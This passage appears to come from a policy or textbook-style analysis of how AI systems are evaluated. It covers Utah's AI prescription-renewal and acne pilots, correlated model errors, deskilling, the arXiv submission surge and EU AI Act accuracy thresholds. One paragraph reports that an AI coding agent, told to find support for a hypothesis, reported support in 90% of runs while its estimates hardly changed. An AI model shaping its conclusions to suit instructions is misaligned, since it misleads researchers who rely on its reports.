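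The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, ranging from vitamins to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) names four exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and five statins, which lower cholesterol, although the Office explains elsewhere in the memo that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins.

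The system must refer a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, involves conflicting information or suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can refer it to a doctor.

### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | What Doctronic starts measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Approval rate, agreement with doctors, technical success |
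| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

The agreement calls these measures "benchmarks" but sets no required level for any of them. Nothing in the text settles whether phase two may begin if doctors agree with the system 80% of the time, or even 99%. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves on from phase one, but doesn't define that term either.

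The rules for stopping are also open-ended. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the agreement lapses if Doctronic breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem. The state can therefore act without waiting for statistical evidence. But because there is no intervention threshold, neither patients nor the company can tell in advance what would make the state act.

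Sources disagree about whether the quota of 250 applies to each drug class or to the whole programme. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same rule. Doctronic's agreement twice refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", without mentioning classes, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the figure as 250 patients. Doctronic may have promised reporters something stricter than the agreement, but the binding quota is 250 patients for the whole programme. The state's list sorts drugs into nine classes, so a quota for each class would mean 2,250 reviewed renewals before renewals in every class became automatic.

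### What 250 patients can show

If doctors found no serious errors in 250 independent renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

The evidence would probably be weaker than this, because the quota counts patients, not renewals. The system has recommended renewal in 72% of cases so far. At that rate, 250 patients with one request each would produce about 180 recommended renewals, and finding no errors in those would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.7%. Patients who return with a second prescription add renewals, but these aren't fully independent, since someone who forgets to mention a kidney problem once may well forget again.

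Some drugs on the list are also much more dangerous than others. Five of the 192 are in the class that prevents blood clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, about seven of the first 250 patients would request one of these five, and seven cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. Real requests won't be spread evenly, but a single quota for the whole list doesn't guarantee a minimum number of cases for the riskiest drugs.

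Utah could fix this by ending full review one drug class at a time, starting with the safest. For blood thinners, it might want to rule out a serious error rate of 0.1% or higher, which would take 2,995 reviewed cases with no serious errors. At five minutes per case, a doctor would need about 250 hours, which seems a reasonable amount of work for evidence about drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

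The later phases add some evidence. If all 1,250 patients in the first two phases had one clean renewal each, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%. In phase two, however, a patient may already have taken the medicine before a doctor spots a mistake. In phase three, errors can stay hidden for longer. If the system handled 2,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in two of them (0.1%), doctors reviewing a random 10% would come across one of these errors about every five months.

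### The results published in May 2026

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as overdue laboratory tests. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

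| Out of every 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| **System recommends renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor approves | 655 |
| First doctor queries it, second approves | 43 |
| Neither approves | 22 |
| **System refers the patient to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor finds the referral appropriate | 193 |
| Doctor finds it overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had queried, and might also have queried some renewals that the first approved. If the two doctors are interchangeable and judge independently, the second should query renewals the first approved as often as they approve ones the first queried, which is about 6% of all recommendations in each case. On that assumption, both doctors would approve only 85% of the recommendations and would disagree on about 12%.

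This estimate fits the claim in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. It also shows that with a pass mark of, say, 90%, the system would pass if only one doctor had to approve but fail if both did.

Doctors who work for Doctronic, the company being tested, made these judgements. The state has started an independent review but has not yet reported the results. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If there were 180 recommendations, the 95% interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 95%.

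In July 2026 the programme was still in phase one and Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's original 12 months ended in October, though it allows one extension of up to a year. That month, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) included Doctronic among four AI pilots in the state.

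### Is agreement with a doctor the right measure?

Agreement with doctors is quick to measure and makes sense as a first check, because a system that doctors often overruled would not be ready to work alone. But a high rate of agreement is weaker evidence that a system is ready than it appears to be.

The 91% covers only the cases in which the system recommended renewal. If referrals are included, doctors and the system agreed on 848 of every 1,000 requests, or about 85%. If doctors would have renewed the prescriptions in the 87 cases where they thought the system overcautious, a program that approved every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time, because doctors approve most renewals. The system's 85% is better than that, but by less than the 91% suggests.

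The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner has noticed unusual bruising and the system doesn't ask about it, the doctor may approve the renewal, as the system did, because that information doesn't mention the bruising. The British trial of medical chatbots showed that patients may not mention such symptoms unprompted. To find these errors, Utah could have independent doctors interview a random sample of patients without seeing the system's questions or its recommendation.

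A rate of agreement also counts every disagreement equally, although a dispute over whether a blood test is recent enough matters less than a dangerous drug interaction. Utah's pilot has partly dealt with this because Doctronic graded disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot. None of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate". An outside red team had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

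The same report mentions no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the service when a doctor approved every renewal. It is much weaker evidence that the AI would be safe without that approval, because the doctors may have stopped the renewals that would have caused harm.

The state ultimately needs to know whether patients stay well. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but patients who end up in hospital may not tell the website that renewed their prescription. Phoning a random sample of patients a month after renewal would reveal common problems, such as side effects or confusion over doses. Detecting rare deaths would require closely following far more patients than the pilot has planned to.

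### What missed refills add to the comparison

Doctronic and the state both argue that patients can also be harmed by not getting their medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. A system that keeps people on drugs they need could be worth having even if it sometimes makes mistakes that a careful doctor wouldn't.

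The size of that benefit is unclear. People miss medicines because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't pay, and a faster renewal doesn't help them remember. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who can't afford the drug. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The Axios reporter who tried the service had recently refilled the prescription, so an automatic renewal would have brought no health benefit.

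Whether the service does more good than harm depends heavily on who uses it. In an invented example, 5% of 10,000 renewals go to people who would otherwise have run out of medicine, and one in 100 of these people would have ended up in hospital as a result. The system then prevents five hospital admissions, so it does more good than harm only if its errors cause fewer than five extra admissions compared with the usual process, or under 0.05% of renewals. A clean record on 250 patients can't show that the rate is anywhere near that low.

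Utah promised to track whether patients took their medicine and received it on time in the Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Three months in, it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Measuring the benefit later is awkward if expecting it is part of the reason for accepting less supervision. Utah could use pharmacy records in phase one to compare how many days patients went without medicine before and after they joined. Since people often join just as they are running out, it would also need to compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

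The Office also considers in its memo whether the system should have to see a patient's full medical record, including test results and notes from recent visits. It compares the system with how doctors and pharmacists renew prescriptions now. Emergency doctors often prescribe without the full record, and busy clinics sometimes approve refills with little individual review. Requiring the record would hold the AI system to a standard that many human services don't meet.

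The Office acknowledges the weakness in this argument. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, but the AI system has only her typed answers and a list of past prescriptions. The full record also matters most in long-term illness. But a strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah. So the Office recommended a compromise. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to suggest retrieving her record or booking a free video appointment, and note her reason if she declined both.

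### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. They objected that the state had told them about it only after it started, and that a renewal is a medical decision in which a doctor checks for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. (ABC News dates the letter to March, but the state's reply gives 20 April.)

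The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the service already met the ordinary standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the results as they came in. The state and the board later set up a joint working group.

The reply is a convincing defence of phase one, but it doesn't answer the more important objection, which is to what comes next. The American College of Physicians opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time, because a refill request can be when someone notices that a condition is getting worse. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen likewise rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk paperwork, and cited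 an analysis of the pilot by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine.

Criticism from doctors and pharmacists led to changes. In May, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, and a visit to a doctor at around day 90. According to the state's slides, one drug has since come off the list. These changes didn't require a pass mark or a large sample, because specialists could see from the list alone that some drugs needed more care. A count of agreements might have included very few patients taking those drugs.

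Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, warned in JAMA Health Forum about "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after its initial approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it overcautious. That might help patients, but the May results are from before any such change. If the system approved half of the cases it now refers, and picked them no better than at random, doctors' agreement with its recommendations would fall from 91% to about 81%. Doctronic would need a new set of reviewed cases to show that it had done better.

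Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues that AI systems that act like clinicians should have to meet common standards before they practise, as doctors do. The state's slides list a similar idea for the future, a "digital residency" under state supervision. Gradual independence works for trainee doctors partly because they have passed years of examinations on cases they may not see in training. Utah's agreement has no equivalent examination on rare but dangerous cases, which are unlikely to appear among 250 ordinary patients.

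It is also unsettled who pays when the system makes a mistake. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts had not yet decided how far the company behind such a system is responsible. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. A company that doesn't pay for its errors has less reason to insist on a high threshold before doctors stop checking renewals.

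### A smaller quota for acne

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month and send photographs of their faces. The system can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and refers patients who need anything else to a clinician.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Issue new ones for acne |
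| Doctor approves beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Error rate that a clean first phase leaves open | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The Nolla figures come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, described the later review slightly differently, as covering about 500 more patients instead of ending at the 500th patient.

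A smaller quota is easier to defend for acne creams than for blood thinners, because most mistakes will do less harm. But Nolla's system has a harder task than Doctronic's, whose patients already have a diagnosis and a prescription from a human professional. Nolla's has to recognise acne in a photograph and choose the treatment. Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but he gave no error rate. If the system made no errors, a test of that size could rule out an error rate above 0.03%, but only if the cases resembled the patients and photographs the system now receives.

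Utah seems to have learned from its dispute over Doctronic. According to the director of the AI office, members of the medical licensing board helped develop the new Nolla pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its system's outputs and requires it to let outside auditors check its data. Nolla's 12-month period starts when the service opens, whereas Doctronic's started when the parties signed, more than two months before the state announced the launch.

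Nolla checks on its patients every week, so it can find out whether their skin has improved or become irritated, as well as whether a doctor would have chosen the same cream. Patients who stop replying may be those whose treatment failed, so the company should count them and try to reach them before it reports results for the rest.

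## How can effects on institutions and society be counted?

Utah's doctors review prescriptions one at a time. They could find every renewal reasonable while pharmacists across the state spent hours ringing patients with questions, and the agreement rate would not record that work. It would be a systemic effect, the last of the three levels of evaluation. A system can meet its threshold in every single use and still do harm in total, in four main ways:

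- *Volume.* A low error rate produces many errors if enough people use the system.
- *Shared errors.* Many people get the same wrong answer because they use the same model or similar ones.
- *Changed behaviour.* People lose skills or habits that they need when the system is absent or wrong.
- *Moved burdens.* People who never chose the system have to do extra work because others use it.

### Multiplying errors by use

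Google answers many searches with an AI Overview, a short summary from a language model. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested 4,326 searches using a standard set of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded the model. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour.

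| Share of searches with an Overview | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 57 million |
| All | 9% | 51 million |
| Half | 9% | 26 million |

TechSpot published the highest of these figures. Chandler's *Google AI Overviews* (2026) gave a total of 225 billion a year, which matches the lowest. The two totals differ mainly because not every search produces an Overview, as The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) points out. Neither total is based on a measured share of searches that produce one.

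The error rate is uncertain too. Test questions differ from people's real searches, and Google says the study has "serious holes". The Decoder also notes that Oumi didn't compare the Overviews with ordinary search results, which also contain errors. So the table estimates how many wrong answers Google displays, but it can't show how many more people the Overviews mislead than ordinary results would.

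For news, the error rate is better documented than the volume. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they assessed from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, most often with the sources. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* adds that 20% of the answers had major accuracy errors and that 7% of online news consumers used such assistants for news. If the assistants answered a million news questions a day, a made-up figure, 200,000 of the answers would have major accuracy errors at that rate. The assistants have changed since 2025, so the rate may be different now.

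A large total harm doesn't by itself change the decision. Under the cost rule, ten times as many questions bring ten times the harm and ten times the benefit, so a system worth having for one person is worth having for a million. Volume matters when harm grows faster than use. Suppose the benefits agency's chatbot makes serious errors in 0.39% of answers, exactly its limit, and a tribunal can hear 50 late appeals a month. At 10,000 questions a month, 39 claimants miss their deadline and the tribunal hears them all. At 100,000 questions and the same error rate, 390 miss it and 340 of them get no hearing.

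### Errors that many people share

If 100 telephone advisers each misunderstand a different one of 100 equally common rules, they are wrong 1% of the time, and a claimant who rings again will probably get the right answer. A chatbot that misunderstands one of those rules is also wrong 1% of the time, but everyone who asks about that rule gets bad advice, and asking again doesn't help. However, engineers can correct the chatbot's error for everyone at once.

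Checking a chatbot's answer with another company's chatbot catches fewer errors than it would if the two made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

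Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank real CVs for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, where 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, using a single model gave the successful applicants more choice of employer. The same number of people found jobs either way, so shared errors mainly affected who was left out.

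Comparing models in pairs can also miss the worst case, in which all of them fail together. The table shows two invented groups of three models answering four questions.

| Question | Models wrong in group A | Models wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions, and any two models are both wrong on one. But in group A, every question has at least one model that gets it right, while in group B all the models get question 1 wrong.

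*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. They all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. For each multiple-choice science question, at least one model chose the right answer, but when the models had to answer the same questions without options, they all failed on 12.7%. A claimant asking for advice doesn't supply a list of possible answers, so her situation is closer to the test without options.

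Shared habits can make outputs similar to each other whether they are good or bad. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers received ideas from generative AI. Readers judged the individual stories more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other. Under a threshold for the quality of each story, this result would have counted as an improvement.

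AI use doesn't always lead to uniformity, though. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Over 20 runs each, Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses. Instructions swayed the agents' conclusions more easily than their estimates. When told to look for support for the hypothesis, Claude Code reported support in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed.

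### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. This software doesn't generate text, but doctors' reliance on it may resemble caseworkers' reliance on a chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of doctors who had begun to use such software routinely. Before it was introduced, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software.

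The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so heavier workloads may explain some of the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

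| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. But the uncertainty ranges include a fall of about five percentage points in either group, close to the six-point fall in Poland. Most of the doctors did only about 100 colonoscopies with the software, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after losing access to it. The trial is evidence that a large, rapid loss of skill is less likely, but it provides little information about the effect of years of use.

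Even a real loss of skill has to be weighed against the gain. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which the software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors gained those 14.4 points whenever they had the software and lost six points whenever they didn't, patients would benefit overall as long as doctors used it in more than about 29% of examinations. The two figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough guide. A hospital that has the software every day might accept the loss, but it should occasionally test its doctors without it, because a fault could disable the software in every examination room at once.

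### Work passed to other people

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen each submission. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its submissions for three Septembers.

| September | Submissions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 |
| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

If submissions had kept growing at the 2016–2024 rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It received about 15,700 more than that, which is a rough estimate of the recent surge. Not all of the extra submissions are due to AI, and some are good papers. But the month's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every 4.5 papers. At that rate, the surge may account for about 3,500 tickets.

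A test of an AI writing tool would probably count each finished paper as a success for its author, but it would leave out the time moderators spend on it and the effect on other researchers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

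On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the limit by having different co-authors submit, because it applies only to the submitter.

### Why randomising individuals can mislead

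Randomising individuals works only if one person's use of the AI doesn't affect anyone else's result. Suppose 200 claimants want to see a housing adviser who has 100 appointments, and the agency's chatbot helps people book faster.

| | With the chatbot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the chatbot | | 100 of 200 get an appointment (50%) |
| Trial gives it to a random half | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
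| Everybody has the chatbot | 100 of 200 (50%) | |

The trial shows a benefit of 40 percentage points, but giving everyone the chatbot would produce no overall benefit, because the adviser would still have only 100 appointments. The people with the chatbot gained only what the others lost. A larger trial would make this misleading estimate more precise but would not correct it.

The trial can also understate the chatbot's benefit if claimants pass on its advice to neighbours in the control group, because those neighbours then do better too. Penda Health's trials in Kenya could have had this problem, since clinicians with and without the AI tool worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other.

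### Comparing whole groups

The agency can avoid this by randomising whole towns, so that either everyone competing for the same appointments has the chatbot or no one does. In the example, half the claimants would get an appointment in towns with the chatbot and in towns without it, so the trial would correctly find no effect. The groups have to be large enough to contain the effect. If one adviser served all the towns, claimants with and without the chatbot would again be competing for the same appointments.

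Randomising groups instead of individuals makes a trial much less precise, because people in the same town have similar results. The correction for test questions written from the same template also applies here. With 20 towns, 200 claimants in each and a correlation of 0.05 between results in the same town, 4,000 claimants provide about as much information as 365 independent ones.

An agency that plans to give everyone the chatbot eventually can introduce it in stages. It might start with two of its 20 towns and add two more each month, in random order. Each month it compares the towns that have the chatbot with those still waiting. This is called a *stepped-wedge* trial, and Sánchez mentions one in acute stroke care. The design suits effects that appear within weeks. It is weaker for loss of skill, which may take years, because by then every town will have the chatbot.

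If the chatbot is already in use in some towns, the agency can compare changes over time there with changes in towns without it. Suppose the share of claimants who miss a deadline rose from 10% to 13% in towns with the chatbot and from 10% to 12% in towns without it. The chatbot's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or one percentage point. This assumes that the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the chatbot, which the agency can partly check by comparing their earlier trends.

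A simple before-and-after comparison lacks this protection. In October, the first month of its new limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The record doesn't prove the limit failed, because October has one more day than September, so daily submissions rose by only about 1%, and they might have risen much more without the limit. arXiv could have learned more by first introducing the limit in a few randomly chosen subjects, though moderators in the other subjects would have had to wait for relief.

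Some totals can be measured only across a whole sector. An employer that audits its own hiring model can't see whether every other employer has rejected the same applicants. Kim and colleagues want the organisations that publish model rankings to track correlated errors continuously, which would take little extra work because they already give many models the same questions. As the example with three models shows, these organisations should publish results for each question as well as averages for each pair. This monitoring can reveal that a problem is growing, but finding out why usually requires one of the group comparisons.

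### Turning totals into thresholds

The agency could give each mechanism its own intervention threshold. The levels below are invented.

| What the agency counts | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines linked to the chatbot | 40 a month | Stop adding users |
| Claimants who received the same wrong answer | 20 | Correct it and contact all of them |
| Caseworkers' accuracy without the chatbot, tested twice a year | A fall of 5 points | Schedule regular work without it |
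| Tribunal staff's hours per 100 claimants | 10% above towns without the chatbot | Review before expanding |

A cap on total harm lowers the permitted error rate as use grows. A cap of 40 missed deadlines a month allows an error rate of 0.4% at 10,000 questions a month, but only 0.04% at 100,000. To show in advance that the chatbot meets the 0.4% rate, the agency would need 748 test questions without a serious error. For the 0.04% rate, it would need 7,488.

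The cap should count only harm beyond what the comparator would have caused. If the telephone line would have led 300 of the same claimants to miss their deadline, a chatbot that led 100 to miss it would be a large improvement, but an absolute cap of 40 would block it.

A limit on scale is easier to enforce because it only requires counting uses. It suits cases where someone else's capacity is fixed, as with the tribunal's 50 late appeals or the moderators' hours. The agency could hold the chatbot at 10,000 questions a month until the tribunal hires more staff.

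Scheduled reviews are more flexible. The agency might stop at 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 questions a month to ask the tribunal and the housing charities what has changed.

### Causes, benefits and control

The Polish study and arXiv's figures both show that causes are hard to separate, but an organisation may not need to separate them before it acts. arXiv's limit applies to every paper, whether or not AI helped to write it, so arXiv didn't have to prove how much of the surge AI had caused. But the limit also restricts productive researchers who did nothing wrong, and better evidence about causes would allow a narrower rule.

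A system's benefits add up across society, just as its harms do. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit ties the pace of science to the time of volunteer moderators, when AI lets researchers get from question to result in days. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support for reading mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Over 100,000 women, that is about 140 more cancers found, although the trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary treatment. A fair total has to include gains like these, and it should also record who gets them, because at arXiv the authors benefit from faster writing while the moderators do the extra work.

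No single company controls most of these totals. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of the AI answers about news, each could truthfully say its own share of the errors was small. arXiv could impose a limit because every submission passes through its website, and a benefits agency controls how many of its own claimants use its chatbot. No organization has similar control over hiring. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when several firms use the same one. To find the applicants whom every firm rejects, auditors would need to combine the firms' records.

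## What do regulators require?

So far, the benefits agency has been free to choose its own thresholds. In the European Union, the makers of some AI systems will soon have to set a threshold before testing, although they can choose the number themselves. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for many AI products with a medical purpose before they go on sale.

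### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires accuracy only of *high-risk* systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems in listed fields, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and that need an outside assessment before sale.

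The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules would probably fall outside it, even if bad advice caused many claimants to miss a deadline. If the agency used the chatbot to assess claims, the accuracy rules would apply. The duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An agency that builds a chatbot on a model it has bought is therefore a provider too.

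Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| New system in a listed field | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market by then | Only after a significant change to its design |
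| The same, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Articles 60 and 72, on real-world testing and monitoring, are not in the postponed sections. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are, so in practice all these articles will probably start to affect providers on the same dates.

The exemption for older systems covers every later copy of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. This rule suits machines better than chatbots, whose underlying AI models may change several times a year. The amended article doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, though OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests it should.

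### A threshold fixed before the test

Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the term most naturally means a limit on how often something may happen, such as wrong answers in at most 10% of cases. Article 9(8) doesn't require a provider to state how confident it must be that the system meets the limit.

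That omission matters because the agency's chatbot, which got 460 of 500 answers right and made five serious errors, could pass or fail depending on how the threshold is worded.

| Threshold fixed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 90% of test answers correct | Pass (92%) |
| 95% confidence that at least 90% of answers are correct | Fail (lower bound 89.7%) |
| Serious errors in at most 1% of test answers | Pass (1%) |
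| 95% confidence that serious errors are at most 1% | Fail (upper bound 2.1%) |

Fixing the threshold before the official test stops a provider from lowering it after seeing the score, but the provider can still run informal tests first and choose a threshold the system will meet.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the European Commission, in its request for technical standards, used "accuracy" to mean a system's ability to do the task it was designed for. A benefits chatbot that gave correct but incomplete answers could therefore fail to meet the requirement.

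The provider's technical documentation must name the metrics, justify them, and give the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. The agency would have to report the 60% accuracy for people writing in a second language as well as the 92% overall. It would also have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

The provider sets the threshold, within limits. Under Article 9, it must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 8, quoted in EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, ties compliance to the system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If most comparable systems reached 97%, a provider would have trouble defending a threshold of 85%.

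### Why the Act gives no figures

EU product laws usually describe the result a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards. This approach also makes sense for AI, because no single figure would suit a mole detector, a program that marks exams and a system that ranks job applicants. Even for the mole detector, a legal minimum of 99% accuracy would have allowed the version that never flags a mole and ruled out the one that finds the most melanomas. A figure chosen in 2024 might also seem too lenient by the time it took effect.

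However, the company choosing the threshold benefits from a low one, and in most of the listed fields it also assesses its own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that providers will settle for superficial tests, and they note that outside auditors often lack the access needed to identify the value judgements in a metric.

Open wording is easier to justify for the threshold itself than for the procedure. The Act could have let providers choose the number but required them to state a confidence level and send the threshold to an authority before the final test, much as medical researchers register a trial before starting it. This procedure would work equally well for AI that assesses moles or exams, and it would make it easier to spot a threshold chosen to suit the provider.

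### What happened to prEN 18229-2

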